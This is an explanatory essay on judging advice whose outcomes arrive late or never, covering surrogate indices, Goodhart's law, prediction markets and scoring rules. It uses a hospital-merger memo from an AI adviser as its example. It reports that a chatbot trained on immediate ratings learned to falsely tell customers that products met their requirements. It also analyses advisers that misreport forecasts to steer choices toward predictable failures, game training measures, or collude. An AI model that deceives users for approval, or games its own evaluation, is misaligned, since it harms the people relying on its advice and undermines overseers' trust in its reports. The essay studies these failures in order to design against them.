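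The index agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but always answering "no effect" would have agreed about 80% of the time, because most versions made no statistically significant difference. Launch decisions are a more informative test. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% deserved it on the 63-day results. The versions picked this way included 65% of all those that deserved a launch and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

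Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good ideas is acceptable because Netflix could make up for it by running about 53% more experiments, which shorter experiments leave room for. This reasoning suits a company that tests hundreds of changes, but not a health authority with one merger to decide on. The test was also fairly easy, because the 63-day outcome was a daily average that included the first 14 days, so part of what the index was predicting was already known.

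Yang and colleagues studied a longer period, using digital subscriptions to *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 subscribers, chosen partly at random. The researchers built an index from six months of revenue and reading habits, and used it to develop a rule for which subscribers should get a discount. After 18 months, they developed a second rule from the actual revenue and compared the two.

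The rule based on the index earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules gave the same answer for 72% of subscribers. So the index did reasonably well, although the true loss could be noticeable. It also did better than rules that maximised revenue over the first few months. Those rules did not detectably beat offering no discounts, perhaps because a discount lowers revenue at first. An index built on one month of data also failed, because no subscriber had yet seen the price go back up.

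The researchers estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three years across two experiments. They used the index to predict three-year revenue, so this estimate is not further evidence that the index works.

Most experience with surrogates is inside companies and never gets published. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports some of it from a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself.

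The exceptions matter more for judging advice, and one group of these reversals involved the quality of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite when it removed some quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. People enjoy clickbait at first and tire of it later, and they may well react similarly to flattering or overconfident advice.

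The workshop participants' optimism is also based on a skewed sample. Platforms usually stop an experiment early if it is clearly going badly, so they have much less long-run evidence about harmful changes than helpful ones. An index also usually works only for changes similar to those it was built on. For example, one that predicts the effects of new notifications may be badly wrong about a new ranking system. The participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a platform can conduct only a few to check its surrogates.

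The best-known failure of a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late outcome, comes from medicine. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The American regulator had approved the drugs on the evidence that they suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, and patients on the drugs died more than twice as often. The case shows that a plausible mechanism and a strong correlation are not enough to make a surrogate reliable, though a single case cannot show how often surrogates fail.

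Surrogates also influence which treatments researchers work on. Bibaut and colleagues cite evidence from cancer research that scientists put more effort into drugs they can evaluate quickly. An authority that judges plans by their first-year results may likewise receive more plans whose benefits appear in the first year.

### When the surrogate becomes the target

In the cases so far, nobody designed the treatment to do well on the surrogate. AI developers often do something close to that when they train a system on a measure or use the measure to choose among its outputs. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

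Part of the problem appears even if nobody games anything. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 plans for the region, and the authority picks the one with the best index. Across the plans, the true number of lives saved per year averages zero and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The errors in the index are just as large and unrelated to the true effects. The predictions then have a standard deviation of

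√(3² + 3²) = 4.24

Out of 100 plans, the one with the highest predicted saving on the index will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 10.6 lives a year. Half of the variation in the predictions is error, so the authority should expect the plan to save only half as many, or 5.3 lives a year, which still makes it a good plan.

Training can do more damage, because it rewards the system for producing the errors. If a system is rewarded for lowering predicted deaths, and the prediction depends on waiting times, it can increase its reward by proposing to remove patients from the waiting list. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar worry from industry. A platform might notice that people who return after 7 days tend to remain users after 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seventh day. More people would then return on day 7, but their return would no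 longer predict whether they stay until day 60 as it did before.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Human approval is the most common target in training AI advisers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people judge advice as soon as they receive it, their rating is a surrogate for how useful the advice turns out to be.

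*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model trains on that surrogate. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers of an online shop. Each customer had three products to choose from and one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or nothing, and rated the service.

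This set-up has a ground truth, so the researchers could score every purchase. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose product did not meet the requirement scored −1. A customer whose product did meet it scored

lowest price of any suitable product ÷ price paid

which is 1 for the cheapest suitable product and less for a dearer one. The researchers called this score true utility, and put the satisfaction ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 so that they could compare the two.

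The chatbots were versions of Meta's Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and provided 10,000 comparisons for training. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. By the end, one chatbot had an average rating of 0.97, almost the maximum, but a true utility of −0.71, which means its customers would have been much better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to tell customers that products met their requirements even when the products did not.

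Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the feedback. In this method, which they call hindsight simulation, the large model also simulated the outcome of each simulated purchase, so the customer found out whether the television had 8K resolution before judging the service. The chatbot trained on these later judgements had a rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. An assessor who compared the two chatbots by their ratings would have picked the one that misled its customers.

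A customer who rates advice on the spot has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome comes from a model that does not rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. When they used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

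Results were similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses. The effects also spread beyond the task. On a test of whether a model can spot made-up answers to questions, the original 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 0.57. It fell to 0.50 after training on immediate ratings in the shop, and was 0.58 after training with hindsight.

The researchers then gave 200 people the same kind of shopping task, with half using a chatbot trained each way:

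| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned how their purchases had turned out, their ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. A survey taken on the day the health authority receives its memo could be just as uninformative.

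The models were small even when the study came out, and they are now old. The customers in training were simulated, although their preferences matched those of the human majority in all ten scenarios the researchers checked. The volunteers were not spending their own money. Larger models might mislead customers less or do it more skilfully, and these experiments cannot show which.

For the hospital memo, the bigger limitation is the simulated outcome. The large model could look up in a table whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody has a table of heart attack deaths over the next ten years, so a simulated outcome of the merger would be another forecast. It would remove the adviser's incentive to please the authority, but it would not correct a mistake that the adviser and the simulation share, such as overlooking the ambulances.

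In one failure from the study, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no way of knowing about the cheaper one. Hindsight covered only the result of the option the customer chose. The researchers also tried giving customers full information about every option. That is possible in a simulated shop, but a health authority that has already merged its hospitals can't see how the other options would have turned out.

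### Citations and benchmark wins

The outcomes of advice about research directions are among the slowest to arrive, so judging that advice depends heavily on surrogates. The most familiar surrogate is citations, which take years to build up. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) refers to earlier work suggesting that citations reflect author visibility and journal prestige more than research quality. A model that learned to predict citations could do well by recognising fashionable topics and famous laboratories.

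Benchmark results arrive sooner and are more objective. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards in natural language processing. For each pair, a model read both ideas and predicted which had scored higher on a given benchmark. The researchers showed the model every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times, so guessing at random would score 25%.

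A model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training on such pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. This skill could save a laboratory from running many hopeless experiments. But on leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so much of what the trained model had learned was probably specific to language processing.

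The model may also have learned to favor newer ideas. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer idea was the winner. Newer methods usually beat older ones, so favoring the newer idea raises the score on past leaderboards, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose between two ideas that its staff proposed this week. The main test could not expose this problem because its ideas came from the same years as the training data. A test on ideas that nobody had yet tried would be more convincing.

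The researchers also trained versions that had to explain their answers. One of them had the best score on the other fields, at 49.1%, and on a set of pairs built by a separate team, at 67.5%. Its explanations became shorter during training, and often consisted of little more than the claim that one idea was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Training had rewarded correct answers and a tidy format, but not informative explanations. A laboratory could trust this model on questions like those it was tested on, but its explanations would be almost no help in deciding whether to trust it on other questions.

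Trehan and Chopra use the judgement of the people who did the research, rather than citations or benchmarks. They took 19 recent machine-learning papers and made 80 pairs, each matching a direction that a paper's authors had recommended for future work with a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Eight AI models saw each pair in both orders, and chose the recommended direction both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs. In a small pilot, ten people saw some of the pairs in one order only, and chose the recommended direction 61% of the time.

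The researchers are right not to treat the authors' choice as the correct answer, because authors may recommend whatever their laboratory is equipped to do. In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction was also the one worded more like the project description, so a rule that always picked the closer wording would have agreed with the authors more often than any of the eight models did. Training a model to agree with authors could easily produce one that recommends more of whatever a laboratory is already doing.

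## Scoring advice when only the chosen option is observed

The adviser forecasts deaths for a region with one hospital and with two, but the health authority can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem since the late 1990s, mostly for markets in which people bet on the consequences of a decision before anyone makes it. Much of what they found also applies to a single AI adviser.

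### Betting on both options

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of $0.30 is a rough forecast of a 30% chance. In a conditional market, the operator refunds all bets unless someone takes a stated option. The health authority could open two conditional markets, both with contracts that pay $1 if heart attack and stroke deaths over the next ten years stay below 900. The first would refund all bets unless the hospitals merge, and the second would refund them unless the hospitals stay separate. If contracts trade at $0.60 in the first market and $0.45 in the second, the merger looks like the better choice.

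These prices are conditional probabilities. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, builds them from ordinary contracts, using the example of war and troop movements. For the hospitals, suppose a contract that pays if there is a merger costs $0.40, and one that pays only if there is a merger and then few deaths costs $0.24. The forecast for a region with a merger is then

P(few deaths | merger) = 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60

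Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 1999 that organisations use such prices to make decisions. He calls the idea futarchy when it applies to government. Voters and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to raise it.

One of Hanson's favourite uses is deciding whether a company should fire its chief executive. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), he guessed it would cost about $1 million to set up markets in the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. A departure is easy to define, and its consequences are visible fairly soon.

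These markets work less well for a hospital merger, because traders would have to wait ten years for their money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a 2025 newsletter from the prediction market site Manifold, points out that traders compare a bet with a savings account. At 4% interest, $0.50 grows to $0.74 in ten years. A trader who knows that a $0.50 contract has a 60% chance of paying $1 would earn more on average by leaving the money in the bank, so the price could stay wrong for years.

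### Why a conditional price can mislead

Even without that problem, a conditional price may not show what a decision would cause, because it forecasts outcomes in cases where someone takes the option, and those cases may differ from the rest in other ways.

Suppose traders think there is a two-in-three chance that a company is in trouble. If it is, its shares will be worth $90 with the current chief executive and $100 without her. If it is healthy, they will be worth $120 with her and $110 without her. The board, unlike the traders, knows whether the company is in trouble, and will fire her only if it is.

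| | She stays | She goes |
|---|---|---|
| Company in trouble (2 in 3) | $90 | $100 |
| Company healthy (1 in 3) | $120 | $110 |
| Average on the traders' information | $100 | $103.33 |
| Price in the conditional market | $120 | $100 |

On the traders' information, firing her would raise the share price by $3.33 on average. But traders know that she will stay only if the company is healthy, so they pay $120 a share in the market where she stays and $100 in the market where she is fired. Firing her therefore looks like a $20 loss. This board already knows what to do, but a shareholder who read the price difference as the effect of firing her would wrongly campaign to keep her.

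Hanson gives a similar example in *Decision Selection Bias*, which is also his name for the problem. He designed the example as a worst case and argues from diagrams of many other cases that the bias rarely reverses the advice. The diagrams vary how the two values are related, but they don't come from a sample of real decisions, so they are only weak evidence of how often reversals happen in practice.

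AI forecasters produce the same kind of answer when someone asks a conditional question. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a 2026 post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about the risk of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model put the risk at about 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. Its reasoning was that a pause had only a 1.5% chance of passing and would probably require a major shock, which would itself cause the damage. The answer was reasonable, but it gave almost no information about what a pause would do, and a policymaker could easily misread it as evidence that a pause would make a disaster far more likely.

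An authority can ask an AI adviser to estimate the effect of a choice, which it can't do with a market price. The adviser may then give a better answer, but no later observation will show directly whether it estimated that effect or the correlation between the choice and the outcome.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson argues that the bias appears only when the decision depends on information that the prices did not include. So his main remedy is for the organisation either to commit to taking whichever option has the higher price or to let the people who know the decision-makers' reasons trade in the market. It should also announce exactly when it will decide, so that traders need not worry about what it might learn later.

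A test on Manifold shows what can go wrong when news arrives between the bet and the decision. The blogger Dynomight devised it, and a user named Bolton Bailey ran it. Traders bet on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always landed heads, with 59% probability, or always landed tails. Bailey would reveal which kind coin B was a day before the market closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund the bets on the other. A contract on the flipped coin paid $1 if it landed heads.

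The price of coin B rose to about 90%. Suppose a trader buys a contract on coin B for x dollars. If it always lands heads, the price will rise after the announcement, Bailey will flip it, and the trader will gain 1 − x. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. The expected profit is

0.59 × (1 − x)

which is positive at any price below $1.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased, but attributes the bias to the order of events, in which the price comes first, then the information, then the decision. The bias did not harm the decision in Bailey's market, because everyone knew the truth about coin B by the time the market closed. Dynomight's second version is more worrying. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. The market is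 then as likely to close before the announcement as after it, and a fair price for coin B is about $0.74. If the market closed early, the worse coin would therefore be flipped. By the same calculation, coin B would still have a higher price than coin A if its chance of heads were only 43%.

Hanson's answer is to add a third option, to wait. Just before each moment when a decision is possible, traders would price "coin A now", "coin B now" and "decide later", so no new information could emerge between the pricing and the choice. This seems right for the coins. It is harder to apply to an organisation, where news leaks out constantly and nobody can list every moment when the board might act.

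The Manifold newsletter defends futarchy differently. It compares the coin market to gerrymandering, which is a real weakness of elections but can be limited by careful design. The newsletter also reports a second experiment, in which traders played rock-paper-scissors against one user. They played whichever move had the highest price and won 4–3. A player who picked moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is no evidence either way, and the newsletter does not treat it as a serious test.

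Committing to follow the prices removes the board's private knowledge from the problem, but traders also know different things from one another. A trader may pay more because they think a high final price for the merger will mean that others have seen good news about the region's finances. But a trader whose own purchase would tip the decision can't rely on other people's knowledge and has to ask what the merger would do. How much bias remains probably depends on how many traders could tip the decision, and there has been little testing with real decisions.

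### The temptation to recommend a predictable failure

A single adviser who forecasts both options faces a simpler temptation that doesn't depend on hidden information. Suppose the authority is choosing between two plans for recruiting night specialists, and each will clearly succeed or fail within a year. The adviser believes plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. The authority will adopt the plan with the higher forecast, then score that forecast by squared error.

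If the adviser is honest, the authority adopts plan A. The forecast of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 whether the plan succeeds or fails, so the penalty is 0.25.

Now suppose the adviser reports 0.05 for plan A and 0.1 for plan B. The authority adopts plan B, and the expected penalty is

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

The adviser has cut its expected penalty by almost two thirds, but the authority's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 10%. Nobody will discover that the forecast for plan A was false, because the authority won't try that plan.

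An adviser that wants a good score has a reason to steer the authority towards predictable options, even if it does not otherwise care which plan the authority adopts. An honest forecast of a probability q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest at 50% and close to zero for an option that is almost certain to fail. Training an AI system on the accuracy of its forecasts for chosen options could unintentionally produce the same behaviour.

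*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives a general condition that can be used to find such flaws. If honesty is always the best policy, an honest adviser's expected reward, which here is the expected penalty with a minus sign, must be a convex function of the adviser's beliefs, meaning that its slope never decreases. If the belief about plan B stays at 0.1 while the belief about plan A rises from zero, the expected reward stays at −0.09 until plan A overtakes plan B, then falls to −0.25 when the belief about plan A reaches 0.5. A convex curve can't be flat and then fall, so under this scoring method an adviser must sometimes be able to earn more by lying.

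Changing the penalty for errors would not solve the problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) summarises the main results. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that ordinary proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash extended the analysis in 2011 to more kinds of decision rule and information. Chen, Kash and others then showed that honest forecasting can be the best strategy if the decision-maker chooses partly at random and gives every option some chance of being chosen.

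### Choosing at random on purpose

In the repaired version, the authority adopts the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. It then divides the penalty by the probability with which it chose that plan. The expected penalty for an honest adviser is

0.9 × (0.25 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 ÷ 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34

The selection probabilities cancel out, so the adviser's expected penalty is the same as if the authority tried both plans and scored both forecasts. The adviser therefore gains nothing by steering the choice. If it reports 0.05 for plan A, the expected squared error on that plan rises from 0.25 to 0.4525, and the total rises to 0.5425.

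This has two costs. The authority's chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The scores also become very uneven:

| What happens | How often | Honest adviser's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A succeeds or fails | 90% | 0.28 |
| Plan B fails | 9% | 0.10 |
| Plan B succeeds | 1% | 8.10 |

Almost a quarter of the expected penalty comes from an event that happens once in a hundred decisions, so an authority with only a few dozen scores would mostly learn whether that event had happened. Choosing at random less often would make the scores even more uneven. If the authority takes the other plan only 1% of the time, it loses only 0.004 in success probability, but the largest penalty rises to 81 and occurs once in a thousand decisions.

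A company that makes thousands of small, reversible decisions might accept this, but it is much harder to accept for the merger. If the adviser is right that merging would prevent 60 deaths, a 10% chance of keeping both hospitals means six more deaths on average, and the authority would have to tell residents that those deaths resulted from a roll of a die. In return it would get a single score, which is very little evidence about the adviser. The authority would also have to stick to the first roll, because an adviser that expects it to roll again when it dislikes the result loses the incentive to be honest.

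Hanson has suggested randomising only a small share of decisions. In a 2006 paper he imagined rolling two dice and, only if both showed a one, tossing a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders would bet on what happens in that case, which comes up on average once in 36 decisions. More recently he proposed that an organisation randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This difference is large when the change is irreversible. An authority that randomly keeps both hospitals can still merge them later, although it would first have to wait long enough to see the results. Hanson says random rejections give good estimates of what happens if things stay as they are, but the estimates for making the change may still be biased.

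Randomisation also works only for one's own decisions. A comment on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a post defending Hanson's idea, gives the example of someone who wants to know how a lawsuit would end if Apple sued them, but can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue. The health authority has the same problem with forecasts that depend on what the government does.

### Scoring without the die

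The authority can avoid choosing at random by scoring the adviser on something it will observe whichever plan it adopts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest using a private signal that the decision-maker already has. The authority might, for instance, commission a confidential survey asking specialists whether they would apply for jobs under each plan. The adviser forecasts the results without seeing them. The authority scores the forecasts at once and then adopts the better plan.

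In the paper's simulations, each signal is correct two thirds of the time. An adviser who gives a plan a probability q of success should then forecast a favourable signal with probability

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = 1/3 + q/3

which is 0.50 for plan A and 0.37 for plan B. The authority can work backwards from these figures to the adviser's beliefs and adopt plan A. In a simulation with three software agents, the decision-maker eventually chose as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information, although the agents took about five million rounds to learn. Nobody in the study tested the method on people.

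A weak signal gives the adviser only a weak incentive to report honestly. If the adviser exaggerates a plan's chances by an amount d, its expected squared error rises by only d²/9, compared with d² if the authority could score the real outcome. As with any surrogate, the authority also has to know how the signal relates to success. If specialists like a plan for reasons unrelated to whether it works, the score rewards the adviser for predicting what they like.

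An authority without a signal of its own could pay one adviser a share of the benefits and use that adviser's information to score the rest. It could also check two advisers' reports against each other, which is a way to score forecasts without any outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer warn that both methods fail if the advisers collude.

Some advisers care about the decision as well as the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall. Suppose the mayor will rent it if the forecast chance of rain is 40% or more, the forecaster believes it is 30%, and the kickback is worth as much to the forecaster as a 0.05 reduction in the squared-error penalty. An honest forecast has an expected penalty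 of 0.21. Reporting 40% raises the expected penalty to 0.22, but subtracting the kickback leaves 0.17, so the forecaster does better by lying.

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which adjusts the payment so that the forecaster's total reward, including any benefit from the decision, behaves like a proper scoring rule. In this example, the mayor could pay the forecaster 0.05 whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster would then lose 0.16 by being honest, which is less than the 0.17 still lost by lying.

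The mayor has to know how much the kickback is worth to the forecaster. If she knows only roughly, the forecaster may still distort the forecast, and Boutilier derives limits on how much. With an AI system, the assessor may not know whether it prefers one decision, or how strongly. The rule also assumes that everyone sees the outcome whatever the mayor decides. That is true of rain on the park, but if the authority keeps the old hospitals, it will never see how the merged one would have performed.

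*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) deals with the unseen option by making advisers compete. Each adviser's final score is its own penalty minus its rival's. Suppose two advisers both believe that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B a 10% chance. If both are honest, the authority adopts plan A and the difference is zero. If one of them persuades the authority to adopt plan B by reporting a chance of 0.05 for plan A, both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so the difference is still zero and the dishonest adviser gains nothing. If the authority adopts plan A anyway, the dishonest adviser's expected penalty is 0.2025 higher than its rival's. Each adviser would also gain by exposing the other's lie about plan A, as long as the authority then acted on the honest forecast.

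Competition between advisers removes the reward for steering the authority towards predictable failures, without requiring the authority to choose at random. It does not correct mistakes that the advisers share. Two copies of one AI model may well make the same mistakes, and they might also coordinate easily.

### Finding out who knows more

An authority might settle for learning whether the adviser knows more than it does. Babichenko models this as a contest between a decision-maker and an adviser, with a government and its opposition as the main example. In each period, both pick an option, and the public sees both picks but only the result of the government's pick. After many periods, one side wins a test of which is better informed. Each side cares only about winning.

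The main theorems concern scoring tests, which score every period with the same formula and use the average. The theorems also assume that one side knows everything the other knows, plus something useful.

If both sides pick at the same time, a scoring test can identify the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the government gains points equal to the result when the picks match and loses points equal to the result when they differ. It wins if its average score is zero or more.

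Suppose everyone knows that option 1 is worth 9 and option 2 is worth 1. A government that always picks option 1 will lose, because the opposition will always recommend option 2. The government can protect itself only by picking option 1 a tenth of the time. It then expects to break even whatever the opposition recommends, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. It has to know what the options are worth to find this mixture. A government that knows more than the opposition can always break even by using only what both sides know, but one that knows less will sometimes use the wrong mixture, which the opposition can exploit.

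The test therefore works by making the government choose badly. In this example the public gets an average of 1.8 when it could have had 9. Babichenko proves that when there are two options and both sides pick at once, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the government could achieve by doing its best. Tossing a coin each time would achieve half. A test can reveal who knows more only if the government's choices change when the better option changes, and Babichenko shows that a scoring test can cause this only by making the government choose partly at random.

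If one side picks after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general. Which option is better depends on the value of both, but we observe the result of only one. For example, a government that moves first can choose a safe option every time, and an opposition that knows the risky option is better cannot prove it.

One exception resembles AI advice. Suppose one option has a known result, the other is risky, and the adviser speaks first. A scoring test can then identify the better-informed side by counting only the periods in which the decision-maker takes the risk. The adviser loses points if it recommended a risk that turned out badly or advised against one that turned out well. But this gives the decision-maker a perverse incentive to follow advice it knows is bad, so that it can expose the adviser and win.

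The theorems are less discouraging if the authority can change the rules. It could use a test that treats periods differently, examining the two sides only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and rewarding good results in the rest. Only 100 of the first 10,000 decisions would then be distorted. Babichenko proves that such a test can identify the better-informed side with probability arbitrarily close to 1, without losing any achievable welfare in the long run. If the two sides took turns making the decisions, the authority could just compare their results.

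The most practical change is to ask for forecasts as well as recommendations. Before the decision, both sides forecast the result of each option, and the one with the smaller average squared error on the options taken is better informed. This contest between two forecasters is much like Hudson's. For the merger, the authority's planners and the AI system could both forecast waiting times, staffing and deaths for one hospital and for two.

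All these results describe the long run, which may be very long. For the test with matching picks, Babichenko's proof covers the case of a better-informed adviser only after 16/δ⁴ decisions, where δ is the adviser's average advantage in points per decision. An advantage of 0.1 points would require 160,000 decisions, although a sharper proof might need fewer. Comparing forecasts should take far less data, because each decision can produce many forecasts. The assumption that one side knows everything the other does is also unrealistic for a health authority and an AI system. The system may have read every study of hospital mergers, while the staff know which consultants would resign. The model also assumes that everyone sees each result immediately, and Babichenko expects delays to make the problem harder.

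## Settling questions that never resolve

No future event will settle the hospital memo's three comparisons with keeping both hospitals. Economists have found ways to reward honest answers to questions like these by scoring each person's answer against other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such methods.

### Scoring answers against other answers

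The simplest method is to pay people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels agreed. In Lehmann's example of the method's weakness, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx will still type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the full name.

Expert reviewers have the same incentive. Suppose the authority asks two specialists, working separately, whether the merger plan is safe. Both start by believing that 90% of such plans are safe, and each specialist's reading of a plan is right 80% of the time. A specialist who finds a problem still thinks there is a 69% chance that the plan is safe, and a 62% chance that her colleague will call it safe. If the authority pays the specialists for agreeing, she will keep the problem to herself.

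Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. The authority uses the first specialist's report to forecast her colleague's. It puts the chance that the colleague will say "safe" at 78% if she says "safe" and 62% if she says "unsafe", then penalizes her by the forecast's squared error. A specialist who found a problem does better by reporting it, because her expected penalty is 0.237 if she does and 0.265 if she hides it.

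This works only if she expects her colleague to be honest too. If both specialists always say "safe" without reading the plan, each gets a penalty of 0.05, while two honest specialists average 0.19. Later methods reduce this temptation by asking many similar questions, so that people who always give the same answer score worse, but the authority has only one merger to ask about. In the original method, the authority also has to know the 90% and 80% figures in advance.

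### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't need those figures, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose the authority asks a large group of hospital consultants whether the merger will save lives. "No" is the answer of 40%, but respondents predicted 25% on average, so everyone who said "no" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47. "Yes" is the answer of 60%, against a predicted 75%, and scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. Respondents also get a score for their predictions, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Someone who predicted 25% "no" gets

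0.40 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.60) = −0.05

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a small sample of what others think. A consultant who doubts the merger takes her doubts as a sign that colleagues share them, so she expects doubt to be more common than the average respondent predicts. Answering honestly then gives her the best expected score, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

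The high score for "no" is not evidence that the merger will cause deaths. If many consultants had read the same misleading article, their answers would be honest, surprisingly common and wrong. Prelec's proof applies only to large groups whose members start from the same beliefs.

Lehmann finds the experimental evidence for this family of methods sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend them for policy or business. The main obstacle is that respondents rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. An AI adviser could easily understand the formulas, but it might also be better than people at exploiting them.

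### Two panels that forecast each other

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is much easier to explain. The authority randomly divides forecasters into two panels and rewards each panel for how close its median forecast is to the other's. Suppose one panel's median forecast is 905 deaths with the merger and 950 without it, and the other's is 900 and 960. The panels differ by 5 deaths with the merger and 10 without it. The authority can score forecasts for the option it rejects as easily as forecasts for the option it chooses.

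The hope is that forecasters who try to predict what a capable group will conclude will give their own best guess about the truth. Lehmann describes two studies by Karger and colleagues. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. Some had no reward for accuracy, some were scored on the real outcome, and some learned that they would earn most by predicting what a team of superforecasters had said. Those predicting the superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than those with no reward.

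That is encouraging, but participants may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth. Having two ordinary panels predict each other's forecasts would be a harder test. The second study used reciprocal scoring to estimate how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and nobody could check the estimates. Lehmann also cites a 2025 study in which Atanasov and colleagues tested a related method that scores people against a combination of everyone's forecasts. The method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

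Reciprocal scoring gives people little reason to use information that only they have. A forecaster who has heard that two night specialists plan to resign gains nothing by raising her forecast of deaths, unless she thinks the other panel has also heard this.

### A market that ends at random

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) try to solve this problem by having participants forecast one at a time, with each participant reading all earlier forecasts first. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome.

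Suppose the question is whether the merger will prevent at least 30 deaths compared with keeping both hospitals. A participant changes the forecast from p to q, and the last forecast turns out to be r. Her payment is

r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

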